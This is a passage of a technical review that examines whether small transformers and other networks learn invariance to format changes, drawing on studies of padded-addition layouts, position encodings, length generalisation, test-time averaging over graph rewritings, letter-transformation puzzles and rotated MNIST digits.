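They prove that the variety of gaps in training decides between these mechanisms. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ, the relevant quantity is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

When R is below a threshold, the trained network works for every combination of gaps that fits in its window, including combinations absent from training. It fails on some of these combinations when R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens. R falls from 1 with a single gap to 0.086 with gaps spread evenly from 10 to 30, but only to 0.050 when the range is widened to 10 to 70.

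This result is consistent with the failure at index 0. Kawata and colleagues analyse a single-layer transformer whose attention weights start at zero, so a position that never appeared in training contributes nothing that could interfere with the search for the trigger. In Yudin's networks, an untrained combination of digit and position vector can make the digit unreadable even if the addition does not depend on position. Varied training can lead a network to learn a general mechanism, but the mechanism works only if the network can also represent its inputs.

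High accuracy in two notations does not show that a model represents both in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained transformers on addition modulo 113 in two notations with no tokens in common. They kept 20 networks that scored at least 98% on held-out pairs in both. When they took the internal result of a sum in one notation and read it out in the other, the number was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. They then taught the networks to recognise sums equal to zero, using examples in one notation, and accuracy in the other was 49.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

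Addition alone does not determine how the notations correspond. Doubling every number modulo 113, for example, turns each correct sum into another correct sum, and there are 12,656 such relabellings. When the networks also had to report the larger of two numbers, only the true correspondence fit, and recognition of zero sums in the other notation rose to 77.8%. Yudin's networks have less room for this ambiguity, because a digit is the same token at every position and the consistency loss directly compares the answers. But equal accuracy on addition does not guarantee that new knowledge would carry over between positions, so it would be worth teaching such a network something new at index 16 and testing it at index 64.

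### The ALiBi network

The fourth network has all the repairs but replaces the position table with an ALiBi-style distance penalty. Its accuracy ranges only from 30.7% to 39.7% across the seven indices, and accuracy at the two indices outside the curriculum is close to the rest. It scores 21.4% on held-out pairs. Its problem is the reverse of the baseline's, since its accuracy depends little on position but is poor everywhere.

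Even with equal accuracies at this level, many answers could differ between variants, but a second measurement suggests that at least the correct answers are stable. The network was right on all four variants for 20.3% of pairs, almost as many as the 21.4% it got right in evaluation A. If errors were independent across variants, it would be right on all four for only about 0.2% of pairs. This measure counts only pairs with four correct answers, so the wrong answers may still change between variants.

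The network may have learned something close to a lookup table that works at every position. If half the pairs in evaluation B came from training, an average of 34.3% there and 21.4% on held-out pairs would imply about 47% on the training pairs. A network that memorised 47% of its training pairs and treated (a, b) like (b, a) would get about 24% of the held-out pairs right. That is only slightly above the measured 21.4%, so the network may have learned very little about addition beyond its symmetry. This calculation is rough because the two evaluations may use different formats.

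Yudin suggests that the network needs absolute positions to group characters into numbers. The penalty may add to the difficulty. If it depends only on |i − j|, as defined earlier, it is the same for a digit's left and right neighbors. The strings "12+90" and "09+21" are mirror images with the same distances between their characters, but their answers are 5 and 30. The network can distinguish them only by using something that indicates direction, such as the CLS token or the boundary markers. Its accuracy on new templates drops from 34.5% with markers to 15.5% without them, which is consistent with this explanation.

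Size and training time could also matter. Nevermann and Gros found that smaller ALiBi networks with eight heads broke down considerably faster than larger ones. Yudin stopped every run after 5,000 steps, and networks in the original grokking experiments sometimes improved much later than that. But longer training may not be enough, because in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks trained to add four numbers with relative encodings had still not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. These results cast doubt on whether replacing the position table is a simple fix, but they don't show that relative encodings generally prevent a network from learning arithmetic.

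### Filler, mirrored pairs and sample size

The position test moves the expression by adding filler text, which is its main weakness. The baseline's training data had no filler, so at index 8 both the digits' positions and the filler characters are unfamiliar. The vectors for those characters may be as untrained as the position vectors. The filler also competes with the digits for attention. The fall from 99.0% to 0.7% therefore shows that the baseline fails when filler shifts the expression, but not how much of the drop comes from position alone.

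Two controls would help separate the effect of the new characters from the effect of moving the digits. One is to put the filler after the expression, so that the digits stay in place. The other is to shift the position indices without adding text, as *SHAPE* (2021) does during training.

The position-trained network was trained with filler before every expression, but its accuracy still falls from 97.0% at index 16 to 8.0% at index 8. Unfamiliar characters can't explain that fall, so position has a large effect in this network. It probably does in the baseline too, since both use the same kind of position table.

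Memorisation and symmetry alone could answer 49.5% of the held-out pairs on average, because those pairs have their mirror image in training. A held-out pair of two different numbers has its mirror image in training with probability one half. The 97 pairs of two equal numbers are their own mirror images, so a held-out one never has its mirror image in training.

Even if the baseline got every mirrored pair right, it would need about 93.7% on the remaining pairs to reach 96.8% overall. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.2 points, which means that one of the three runs scored only about 91% or 92%, but even that run must have solved more than 80% of the pairs without a mirror image in training.

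A stricter test would use only one order of each pair. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) does this for addition modulo 113 by keeping only pairs with a > b, which leaves 6,328. But removing mirrored pairs can change what a model learns. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies models that predict from learned similarities between examples. Some splits that treated (a, b) and (b, a) alike gave 0% test accuracy, and in some cases moving one random training pair into the test set raised this to 98%. Transformers may behave differently, but this result is a reason to report accuracy on mirrored and unmirrored pairs separately, in addition to trying a stricter split.

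The remaining weaknesses mainly affect comparisons between similar scores. With 100 sums per position, an accuracy of 97% has a standard error of about 1.7 points in each run, so the differences between the trained positions mean little. The scores of 96.8%, 96.5% and 96.0% on evaluation A are also hard to compare, because it tests each kind of network in its own format. Since the position-trained network scores only 5.7% at index 0, its 96.5% must come mostly from expressions that start at other positions. The repairs therefore preserved accuracy in each network's own format, which is a weaker result than preserving it in the baseline's format.

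Yudin's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. The closest independent result is for ordinary addition. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found that a network's accuracy collapsed when it used learned absolute positions and two-digit sums appeared in a layout for three-digit numbers.

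## Ordinary addition written in a wider layout

In Yudin's experiment, moving the expression also put unfamiliar filler in front of it. Shintani changed the layout using only zeros, which were already in the network's training data. The task is ordinary addition with every number zero-padded to a fixed width, so 49 + 7 = 56 becomes "49+07=056". In the layout for three-digit numbers, the same sum is "049+007=0056".

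The network is a causal transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 16-dimensional vectors, and it writes its answer one character at a time. Shintani trained it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, using learned absolute position embeddings. Averaged over five random seeds, it got every digit right on 92.0% of sums in the two-digit layout but only 0.08% in the three-digit layout, or four correct answers out of 5,000.

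The 92.0% is accuracy on sums the network had trained on, and even practice on those same sums did not carry over to the new layout. Because the sums were not held out, this experiment doesn't show that a network can do well on held-out pairs and still fail when the layout changes.

The added zeros move almost everything. The plus sign moves from index 2 to index 3, the equals sign from 5 to 7, and the last digit of the answer from 8 to 11. A program that reads the first number from indices 0 and 1 gets 04 instead of 49. The answer also needs an extra leading zero, so an ideal network would produce different strings in the two layouts that stand for the same number.

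### Six position schemes

Shintani compared this network with five others. Three use simplified versions of designs made for arithmetic. The "coupled" network gives digits of the same place value a shared position signal, as in position coupling, the "digit-aware" one borrows from Abacus embeddings, and the "symmetry-aware" one follows *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*. The fourth network has no position encoding, and the fifth has absolute embeddings but trains on both layouts.

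The table gives average accuracies in per cent. "Single characters" is the share of characters in the three-digit layout that the network predicts correctly when given the correct preceding characters. The last column covers sums of larger numbers, such as 241 + 320.

| Network | Two-digit layout | Three-digit layout, same sums | Single characters | New three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 92.0 | 0.08 | 20.1 | 0.02 |
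| Absolute, both layouts | 58.9 | 44.3 | 85.4 | 0.00 |
| Coupled | 79.9 | 0.00 | 33.2 | 0.22 |
| Digit-aware | 42.9 | 0.02 | 13.3 | 0.00 |
| Symmetry-aware | 74.8 | 0.00 | 35.7 | 0.06 |
| No position | 9.4 | 0.06 | 8.1 | 0.02 |

Only training on both layouts produced a substantial number of correct answers in the wider one. Shintani counts the higher character accuracy of the coupled and symmetry-aware networks as partial progress, but the progress is small. The first answer character in this test is always 0, and the second is 0 for just over half the sums. If the measure averages over the four answer digits, a program that always wrote 0 would score about 43%, more than either network.

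The digit-aware network and the network without position encoding did not learn the two-digit task well enough to be a fair test of anything else. The coupled and symmetry-aware networks are better evidence that a helpful position scheme cannot replace training on the layout. But these are simplified designs in a very small model, and the result may not hold for the original designs.

The network trained on both layouts was trained on the same 10,000 sums in the wider layout, so its 44.3% is also accuracy on training examples. In the two-digit layout, it scored 33 points lower than the network trained only on that layout, perhaps because such a small network has little capacity to learn both. It got 58.9% of the sums right in the two-digit layout and 44.3% in the wider one, so its answers could differ between layouts for anywhere from about 15% to 97% of the sums. A more informative experiment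 would use the wider layout for only half the pairs in training, then test the network on the other half in that layout.

### Why a random split is a weak test here

Column addition needs one rule for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, or 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rules. The two-digit sums contain all of them.

Shintani wrote a program that records the rules it finds in the training sums and uses those rules to answer new sums. When the test set was a random fifth of the sums, the program got every test sum right. This is almost inevitable, because each rule appears in at least 45 of the 10,000 sums. A random split removes a rule from training only if all of that rule's sums land in the test set, and the chance of that is at most 0.2⁴⁵, less than one in 10³¹. Splits that deliberately withhold some combinations give very different results, shown here in per cent for the same program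 and for a version that also knows that a + b = b + a.

| Test sums | Rules only | Rules and symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 100 | 100 |
| New pairs of units digits | 0 | 85.0 |
| New combinations of tens digits and carry | 0 | 70.1 |
| Sustained carries | 0 | 0 |
| Operands in the opposite order | 9.1 | 100 |

A program can therefore reach high accuracy on a random split of these sums by only looking up pieces that appeared in its training data. It doesn't need to handle place value beyond the two columns in that data.

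The zeros are a little surprising, since a pair of digits missing from the units column could still appear in the tens column. The program seems to keep a separate table for each column. The 9.1% fits this explanation exactly, if the training sums are those with the smaller number first. In that case, the pair of tens digits in a test sum appeared in training only when the two digits are equal, as they are in 450 of the 4,950 test sums. With one table for both columns, the program would have scored about 59%.

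A model that learned each column separately from two-digit sums, as Xu and colleagues expect with absolute encodings, has no rules for adding hundreds digits. This weakens Shintani's argument that missing local rules alone can't explain failures on three-digit sums, since two-digit sums already contain all 200. The layout test avoids this problem because its only new column adds 0 and 0 to a carry, so the drop to 0.08% is mostly caused by the layout.

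### Where the content starts to change

The remaining tests use numbers up to 999. They keep the three-digit layout, but the operands are new, so a wrong answer no longer implies that the network lacks invariance. Shintani divided these sums into three groups: no carry into the hundreds column (241 + 320), a carry into the hundreds column (289 + 173), and a carry into the thousands column (782 + 289). He then added training examples aimed at one error at a time and compared the result with a control given the same amount of other data.

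A network trained on both layouts with the coupled position scheme got none of the sums right in the first two groups and 0.7% in the third. The main reason seems to be the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so in training the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1 and always equalled the carry from the tens column. The rule "copy the carry into the hundreds place" fits every training example, but for 241 + 320 it gives 0 instead of 5.

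The network's scores for the possible characters, called logits, support this explanation. At the hundreds digit, the score for the carry exceeded the score for the true digit by 99 to 288 on average, depending on the type of sum. Repeating familiar examples did not reverse this preference, but examples in which the carry and the true digit differed did. Attention also shifted from the lower digits towards the upper ones. Shintani did not trace the computation through the network's weights, so the carry rule describes the network's behaviour well but does not fully explain its mechanism.

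After this change, the network got the first two digits of the answer right for 68.9% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, compared with 0.1% for the control. It got the whole answer right for only 3.3%, because when the first two digits were right, the last two were both right 4.8% of the time. This is partly a failure of invariance, even though the sums themselves changed. The last two digits of 241 + 320 are the same as those of 041 + 020, so for that part of the answer, changing the hundreds digits only changes the presentation.

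The next experiment began with a network that had already learned to add without the carry rule. Shintani trained copies of it on equal amounts of four kinds of extra data. The percentages below are for whole answers.

| Extra data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Upper digits only | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Lower digits only | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
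| Lower digits with the correct upper digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

Practice on the upper digits made almost no difference, while practice on the lower digits alongside the correct upper ones helped most. The order was similar in a larger network with two layers and 32-dimensional vectors. There, the best kind of data raised accuracy to between 71.6% and 75.3% and beat practice on the lower digits alone for all five seeds in every group. Shintani concludes that the network could often produce the correct upper digits but had trouble attaching the correct lower ones.

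That conclusion fits the comparison, but the experiments don't explain why the control here already got 31.0% of the first group right when the network in the carry experiment got 3.3%. None of the reported controls isolates the cause of this gain, which is larger than the 23 points the best extra data added.

In the larger network, 95% to 97% of the remaining errors with correct upper digits affected only the tens digit. Wrong tens digits were too low on average when no carry went into the hundreds column and too high when one did. Shintani calls this a sign error and designed training data to correct it. In a separate experiment with ten seeds, training on this data raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, and the network did better than its control for nine of the ten seeds.

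The improvement is fairly convincing, but the direction of the errors isn't good evidence of a particular mechanism. With random digits, the correct tens digit averages about 6.1 when there is no carry out of its column and 2.8 when there is. Replacing it with a random wrong digit would therefore make it 1.8 too low on average without a carry and 1.9 too high with one. The control network's errors averaged 2.1 too low without a carry and 1.3 too high with one, so much of the pattern could come from ordinary mistakes with no preferred direction.

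### Longer numbers change both at once

Length generalisation, the subject of the C-RASP theory, mixes the two kinds of change. When a network trained to add 40-digit numbers is tested on 100-digit numbers, digits appear at new positions and distances. The numbers are also new and can contain longer runs of carries. A low score alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

In *Rational Transductors* (2026), for example, a two-layer transformer with learned position vectors was trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits and got none of the 100-digit sums right. The paper attributes this to difficulty passing carries over long distances. But untrained position vectors could have caused the same failure even if the network handled carries perfectly.

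Looking inside a network can help separate the causes of failure. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes networks trained on three-digit sums padded with leading zeros to six digits. One network's accuracy on six-digit sums peaked at about 20% halfway through training, then fell to 2%. At that peak, its attention linked the correct digits in all six columns, so many of its errors must have come from what it did with the digits afterward.

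Researchers disagree about how much carries matter. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* treats them as the main difficulty, because its network with relative positions easily learned addition without carries. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But about 98.5% of random 20-digit sums meet both conditions, so almost any set of errors would show the same pattern unless the test included many sums with fewer carries.

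In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Their networks wrote numbers with the units digit first, so each step needed only the two current digits and the previous carry. A letter before each digit marked its place, as in "a4b2+a3b9=a8b1" for 42 + 39 = 81 (shown here in the usual digit order). These *index hints* make it easier to find the digits that share a place.

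Without the hints, none of the position encodings tested worked well on longer numbers. Networks trained on up to ten digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding digits next to the correct ones. Finding the right digits was therefore a major part of the problem, and the layout helped solve it. Carries may matter more in layouts where the network writes the highest digit first, since that digit can depend on every column below it.

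A model can also fail in the opposite way, by handling longer input but not rare content within it. The Neural GPU, an older architecture that applies the same small operation at every place, got more than 99% of random sums right at much greater lengths than in training. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) then tested it on unusually long carries. Of 1,121 decimal addition networks with different seeds, 94% began to get most answers wrong when a carry had to travel seven to nine digits. Random tests missed this because such long carries are very rare.

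### Large differences between seeds

Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 25 million parameters to add numbers of 1 to 40 digits. Their best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. It used the index hints, reversed digits and FIRE, a learned relative position encoding, and its positions were randomised during training. The ten networks trained this way differed only in their initial weights. All were perfect on sums of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely.

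In a further 15 runs, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data, and both the weights and the order affected the result. Increasing the network to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce the variation. Accuracy on familiar lengths did not help in choosing a network, since every candidate had the same score.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) later repeated this kind of experiment with many more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 networks of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

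One-layer networks failed at every width tested, despite perfect accuracy on familiar lengths. Successful networks first appeared at three layers or two attention heads per layer, and their share then grew gradually with size. Averaging accuracy over a few seeds can therefore give a figure that matches none of the networks. For example, if half the runs get 90% right and the others get 10%, the average is 50%.

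The instability also affects networks that learn from related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on full addition with up to 16 digits and on simpler versions, such as addition without carries, with up to 32. Some then added longer numbers correctly, but accuracy from 17 to 32 digits differed greatly across five seeds and fluctuated during training, while accuracy up to 16 digits stayed stable. Every run used the same data, so the differences came from the initial weights alone.

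Shintani's layout failure is much more uniform across seeds. The five seeds average 0.08%, so their scores add up to 0.4% and no seed can have scored more than that. The 44.3% average for the network trained on both layouts is harder to interpret, because the individual runs could differ widely.

### Harder sums in a familiar layout

*Shattered Compositionality* tests networks on sums with different content but the same layout. The networks trained on random sums of two, three or four numbers from 0 to 999. They then added numbers with the largest possible carry in every column, numbers with the same first two digits, and numbers whose total was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

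| Test sums | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest carries | 99.99 | 99.48 | 95.17 |
| Same first two digits | 99.98 | 99.15 | 97.07 |
| Total near a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03 | 97.22 | 95.25 |

All the networks had scored above 97% on ordinary test sums, so their losses are small compared with the drop from 92.0% to 0.08% in Shintani's results. The results for two numbers are less impressive than they look because there are only a million such sums. If training drew a million examples, as it did for four numbers, it covered about 63% of them.

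Adding four numbers is a better test, since training can cover only a tiny fraction of the 10¹² possible sums. The hardest type, with the largest carry in every column, makes up about one in 9,400 random four-number sums, so a million training examples would include roughly a hundred of them. Those sums also appear in the same layout in training and testing, whereas Shintani's test puts familiar sums in a layout that was completely absent from training.

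The same study found a much larger failure with even rarer content. A network trained to sort four random numbers from 0 to 9,999 was perfect on new random lists, but it correctly sorted fewer than 10% of lists that had one number of each length from one to four digits. Only about 1.7 in 100,000 random lists are like this, and there were only 100,000 training examples. The numbers had no padding, so their lengths also changed the positions of the digits, which makes this another mixed shift. Training on a more balanced range of lengths and on numbers with similar digits reduced the overall error to 1.7%. Even then, the network combined digits from different numbers in 6.6% of lists where two comparisons gave opposite results, compared with 3.6% where they agreed.

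## Graphs, letter puzzles and rotated images

Most of the evidence so far comes from sums, where place value makes position unusually important. Counting the connections in a graph doesn't involve place value. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, and it can be written by numbering the nodes and listing the joined pairs. The list "0-1, 1-2, 2-3" describes a chain of four nodes. Renumbering the nodes and shuffling the pairs could give "1-3, 0-2, 0-3", which is still a chain with three edges.

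Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, trained a four-layer transformer with 0.8 million parameters to count the edges in ten-node graphs. Training used 6,000 batches of 256 newly generated graphs, or about 1.5 million graphs. They trained one version on graphs in a single standard form, a second with 10% of the graphs randomly rewritten, and a third with all of them randomly rewritten. They tested all three on 2,000 held-out graphs, using two random seeds.

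The network trained only on the standard form was 100% accurate on that form but 85% accurate on a random rewriting, so a random rewriting changed its answer for 15% of graphs. Across 16 rewritings, its answer changed at least once for 72% of graphs. If every graph had the same 15% chance of an error on each rewriting, about 93% would have at least one error, so the errors seem to be concentrated on certain graphs.

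This example shows the pattern more clearly than Shintani's layout test because the graphs were held out. The failure is much milder than in Yudin's experiment, where accuracy fell to chance.

The drop may come entirely from the order of the edges. In their other experiments, Tahmasebi and Weber write each edge with its smaller number first and sort the list before shuffling it. If the standard form here is the same sorted list, renumbering a random graph only produces another random graph of the kind used in training, so the shuffled order is the only unfamiliar feature. The answer is the number of pairs in the list, so a network that counted pairs would be right in any order. This network must have relied on some other property of sorted lists, but Tahmasebi and Weber did not examine which one.

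Training on 10% rewritten graphs reduced the flip rate to zero. That was about 154,000 rewritten examples, but a single graph with ten nodes and ten edges has 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, combinations of numbering and edge order, so the network can't have learned each rewriting separately. It also didn't need a consistency loss or several versions of the same graph. But the rewritings in training came from the whole orbit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training left out part of it, as Yudin's position curriculum did.

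Two seeds and one graph size are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Tahmasebi and Weber tried a second task, counting the edges at a given node, but under all three kinds of training some seeds reached 100% and others stalled near 55%, so they report figures only for the first task, edge counting.

### Averaging over rewritings

Tahmasebi and Weber also repaired the first network without retraining it. They gave it 16 random rewritings of each graph, averaged the probabilities it assigned to each possible count and chose the count with the highest average. Accuracy rose from 85% to 99.5%, and to 100% with 64 rewritings.

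To see why this works, let F(g) be the network's vector of scores when transformation g rewrites the input. The average over the whole family of transformations G is

q = (1/|G|) Σ F(g).

Every version of a graph has the same orbit, so q is the same whichever version we start from, and the averaged predictor is exactly invariant even though the network is not. Computing q exactly would take trillions of runs for a ten-node graph, but we can approximate it with a random sample of m rewritings. The typical error is 1/√m times the network's variation across the orbit, regardless of the orbit's size. The measured errors for 1, 2, 4 and 8 rewritings were 1.00, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, which match this formula.

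Their main theorem covers a harder problem, in which we choose one set of m rewritings and reuse it for every network, every input and every way of turning outputs into scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error is at most

(8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ)/m)

in all of these cases at once. The number of rewritings needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of |G|. For some families of changes, such as a series of independent yes-or-no switches, this logarithmic growth is unavoidable.

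For the graph with ten nodes and ten edges, with δ = 0.05, the bound on relative error falls below 1 only at about 240 rewritings. A relative error of 1 is no better than using a single random version, so the theorem doesn't explain why 16 were enough here, but ordinary random sampling does. The bound includes a logarithm because it has to hold for every network at once.

A second theorem concerns language models, whose answers vary randomly between attempts. A common way to improve them is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Tahmasebi and Weber construct two models that behave identically on the original version of a question but have different most likely answers when averaged over all versions. A procedure that uses only the original version can't distinguish the two models, so if they are equally likely, it fails to find the averaged answer at least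 half the time, however many attempts it makes.

### When averaging cannot help

Averaging over versions of an input brings a model closer to the decision it would make using every version, but that decision may be wrong. Tahmasebi and Weber show that the error rate is at most the sum of three terms: the error rate of the full average, the share of inputs whose two highest scores are nearly tied, and the error from using only a sample of versions. Adding more versions reduces only the last term.

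In the tests of pretrained language models, voting worked well when Qwen2.5-7B counted edges in graphs with 24 nodes. The model was right in all 16 versions for only 6% of graphs, in a random version for 38%, and in at least one version for 93%. A vote over the 16 versions was right for 92%. The wrong answers were probably spread over many different numbers, so the correct one could win without a majority.

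Part of that gain comes from making 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts at the original version gave 81%, so rewriting added about 11 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports 83% and 100% for the same comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Voting over multiple attempts made the same model worse at deciding whether an eight-node graph contains a cycle, a path that returns to its starting node. A single attempt was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a vote over 16 attempts at one version and 65% for a vote over 16 versions. The model tended to answer "yes" for graphs without a cycle, however they were written. A vote selects the more common answer, and with only two possible answers, all wrong attempts give the same one.

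Across 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, voting over rewritings was significantly better than repeated attempts at one version in 24 cases and significantly worse in 3. With 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about two or three significant results in each direction, so the gains are convincing as a group. Chance could also account for the number of losses, but all three involve cycles in eight-node graphs, so they probably reflect the same bias.

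Averaging also requires knowing exactly how a rewriting affects the answer. If we reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, the letter of the correct option can change. Tahmasebi and Weber tested this on science questions with four options. Voting over 16 orders gave 94.6% accuracy when they first matched each letter to its original option, but 24.4%, about the same as guessing, when they did not.

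Rewordings by another language model are less reliable than exact rewritings. In one test, only 88% of the rewordings preserved the edges of a 12-node graph. With 24 nodes, averaging over the rewordings that did preserve the edges gave 87% accuracy on edge counting, compared with 100% for exact rewritings. Averaging over 16 versions also requires running the model 16 times for each question. Including rewritten examples in training solved the problem for the small network without these extra runs.

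### Letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A query gives a string and usually two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final answer, which is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning.

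To test changes of format, they inserted an unknown symbol into the query, deleted a symbol, replaced one with an unknown symbol, or combined these changes. Accuracy fell as the noise level increased, and insertion reduced it the most. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations mattered more than changes to the rest of the prompt. Two pretrained models that they fine-tuned on the puzzles showed a similar decline. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% without noise to 32.3% at 5% noise and 1.1% at 30%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 100% to 10.0% and 0.2% at the same noise levels.

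Several of these changes can change the correct answer, so they aren't format shifts in the sense used here. Deleting a letter from APPL creates a new question about APL, and replacing a letter with an unknown symbol removes information. Deleting the name of an operation can turn a two-step puzzle into a one-step one. Inserting a symbol preserves the content if the model is supposed to ignore the symbol. But the symbol never appears in training, and it pushes later letters to new positions. The test therefore mixes unfamiliar input with a position shift, as Yudin's filler test does.

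The figures for the pretrained models are also difficult to interpret. If each symbol in a query with four letters and two operations had a 5% chance of changing, about 74% of the queries would stay intact. Both models answered intact queries perfectly, yet at this noise level LLaMA3-8B's accuracy was 32.3% and the other model's was 10.0%. The noise must therefore affect more of each prompt than the stated 5%. LLaMA3-8B's average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with the correct text that equals 1 for an exact match, was only 0.04 at this level. If 32.3% of its outputs were exactly right, the average should have been at least about 0.32, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

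The task tests change the operations themselves. With two operations, there are four possible two-step sequences. Models trained on three of these got the whole output right for only 0.01% of queries that used the fourth. In two such tests, the intermediate strings were all correct but almost all the final answers were wrong. When models trained on one order of the two different operations had to apply them in the opposite order, every final answer was right but every intermediate string was wrong. The order of these two operations does not affect the final answer, so a model that always used its training order would produce these same results.

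In the length tests, models trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. One model shortened a five-letter string to four letters in its answer. Padding all the training texts to the same length did not help, but joining examples together and cutting the text into segments did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this exposed the models to a wider range of lengths.

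The task and length results show how narrow the models' abilities were, but they don't show a loss of invariance, because the correct output changes with the task or length. It is also unclear whether the models had high held-out accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe their in-distribution test strings as identical to the training strings, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero when familiar letters appeared in new orders. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the pattern in this report than the edge-counting experiment is.

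Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a bound on test error. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a term for sampling error. When the distributions don't overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than any possible loss. The bound then allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure, so the theorem doesn't predict the failures seen in the experiments.

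In a blog post, Goedecke objects that these puzzles involve computation but not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a mistaken one. He also considers the model too small. The first objection limits what the study can show about reasoning in general, but a computation should still give the same result after a harmless change of format. The second objection is weaker against the results for models with 3 billion parameters and for the two larger pretrained models, but the pretrained models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps on this narrow kind of data, which may have made them more brittle. Fine-tuning could also widen their range quickly. In another test, a model learned a new sequence of operations when that sequence made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

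### Rotated digits

Moskalev and colleagues compared learned and built-in invariance using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They left out the 9s because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. They trained five-layer networks with about 230,000 parameters on 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000. In one set of experiments, they rotated the images by quarter turns. In the other, they shifted the images sideways to one of three positions, and pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

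All three kinds of network were trained on randomly transformed images, a method called *data augmentation*. The first kind used only this method. The second also had invariance built into its first layer, which shared weights across the transformations and pooled the results. The third also had a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an image and for a transformed copy.

The researchers compared how the networks reached their answers using *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. They rotated the maps back to a common orientation and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives averages over four seeds.

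| Network | Accuracy, rotations | Map similarity, rotations | Accuracy, shifts | Map similarity, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The first two networks have nearly equal accuracy but very different map similarity. The difference may be smaller than the 0.17 suggests, because Moskalev and colleagues removed every value below 90% of each map's maximum before blurring it. Each map therefore shows only the most influential pixels. Two maps could match over most of the digit and still have low similarity if their strongest points differed.

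The researchers adjusted the strength of the penalty until similarity reached at least 0.95, so that figure is not an independent result. Meeting this target lowered accuracy on rotated digits by 6.1 points, and a weaker penalty might lower it less. Yudin's networks, trained with a similar penalty, showed no comparable loss in their own formats.

Moskalev and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by what they call *spectral decay*, a general reduction in the network's sensitivity to its input. They begin with a linear network, whose output is Wx for an image x and a weight matrix W. If G is a rotation and ε = x − Gx is the difference between the two images, the penalty is ½‖Wε‖². Reducing it in very small steps changes the weights according to

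dW/dt = −Wεεᵀ, so W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt).

The network's response to changes along ε shrinks exponentially, while its response to perpendicular changes stays the same. So the largest singular value of W, which measures the greatest response to a change of fixed size, can't increase.

This proof covers one image, one transformation and no classification loss. For a single image, the network loses only its sensitivity to ε, which the penalty is meant to remove. With many images, their differences point in many directions, and an invariant linear network can use only the average of an image's four rotations. This average has 324 independent values, compared with 1,296 pixels in the 36 × 36 image. But a linear network with built-in invariance would lose the same information, so the linear case doesn't explain why the penalty reduces accuracy more than the built-in method does.

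The experiments with nonlinear networks are better evidence. All three forms of the penalty that Moskalev and colleagues tried reduced both accuracy and the networks' greatest sensitivity to small changes in the input. One form divided the difference by the size of the scores, so a network couldn't reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its scores. These results support a link between the penalty and lower sensitivity but don't prove that lower sensitivity caused the loss of accuracy.

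### Whether learned invariance carries over to new data

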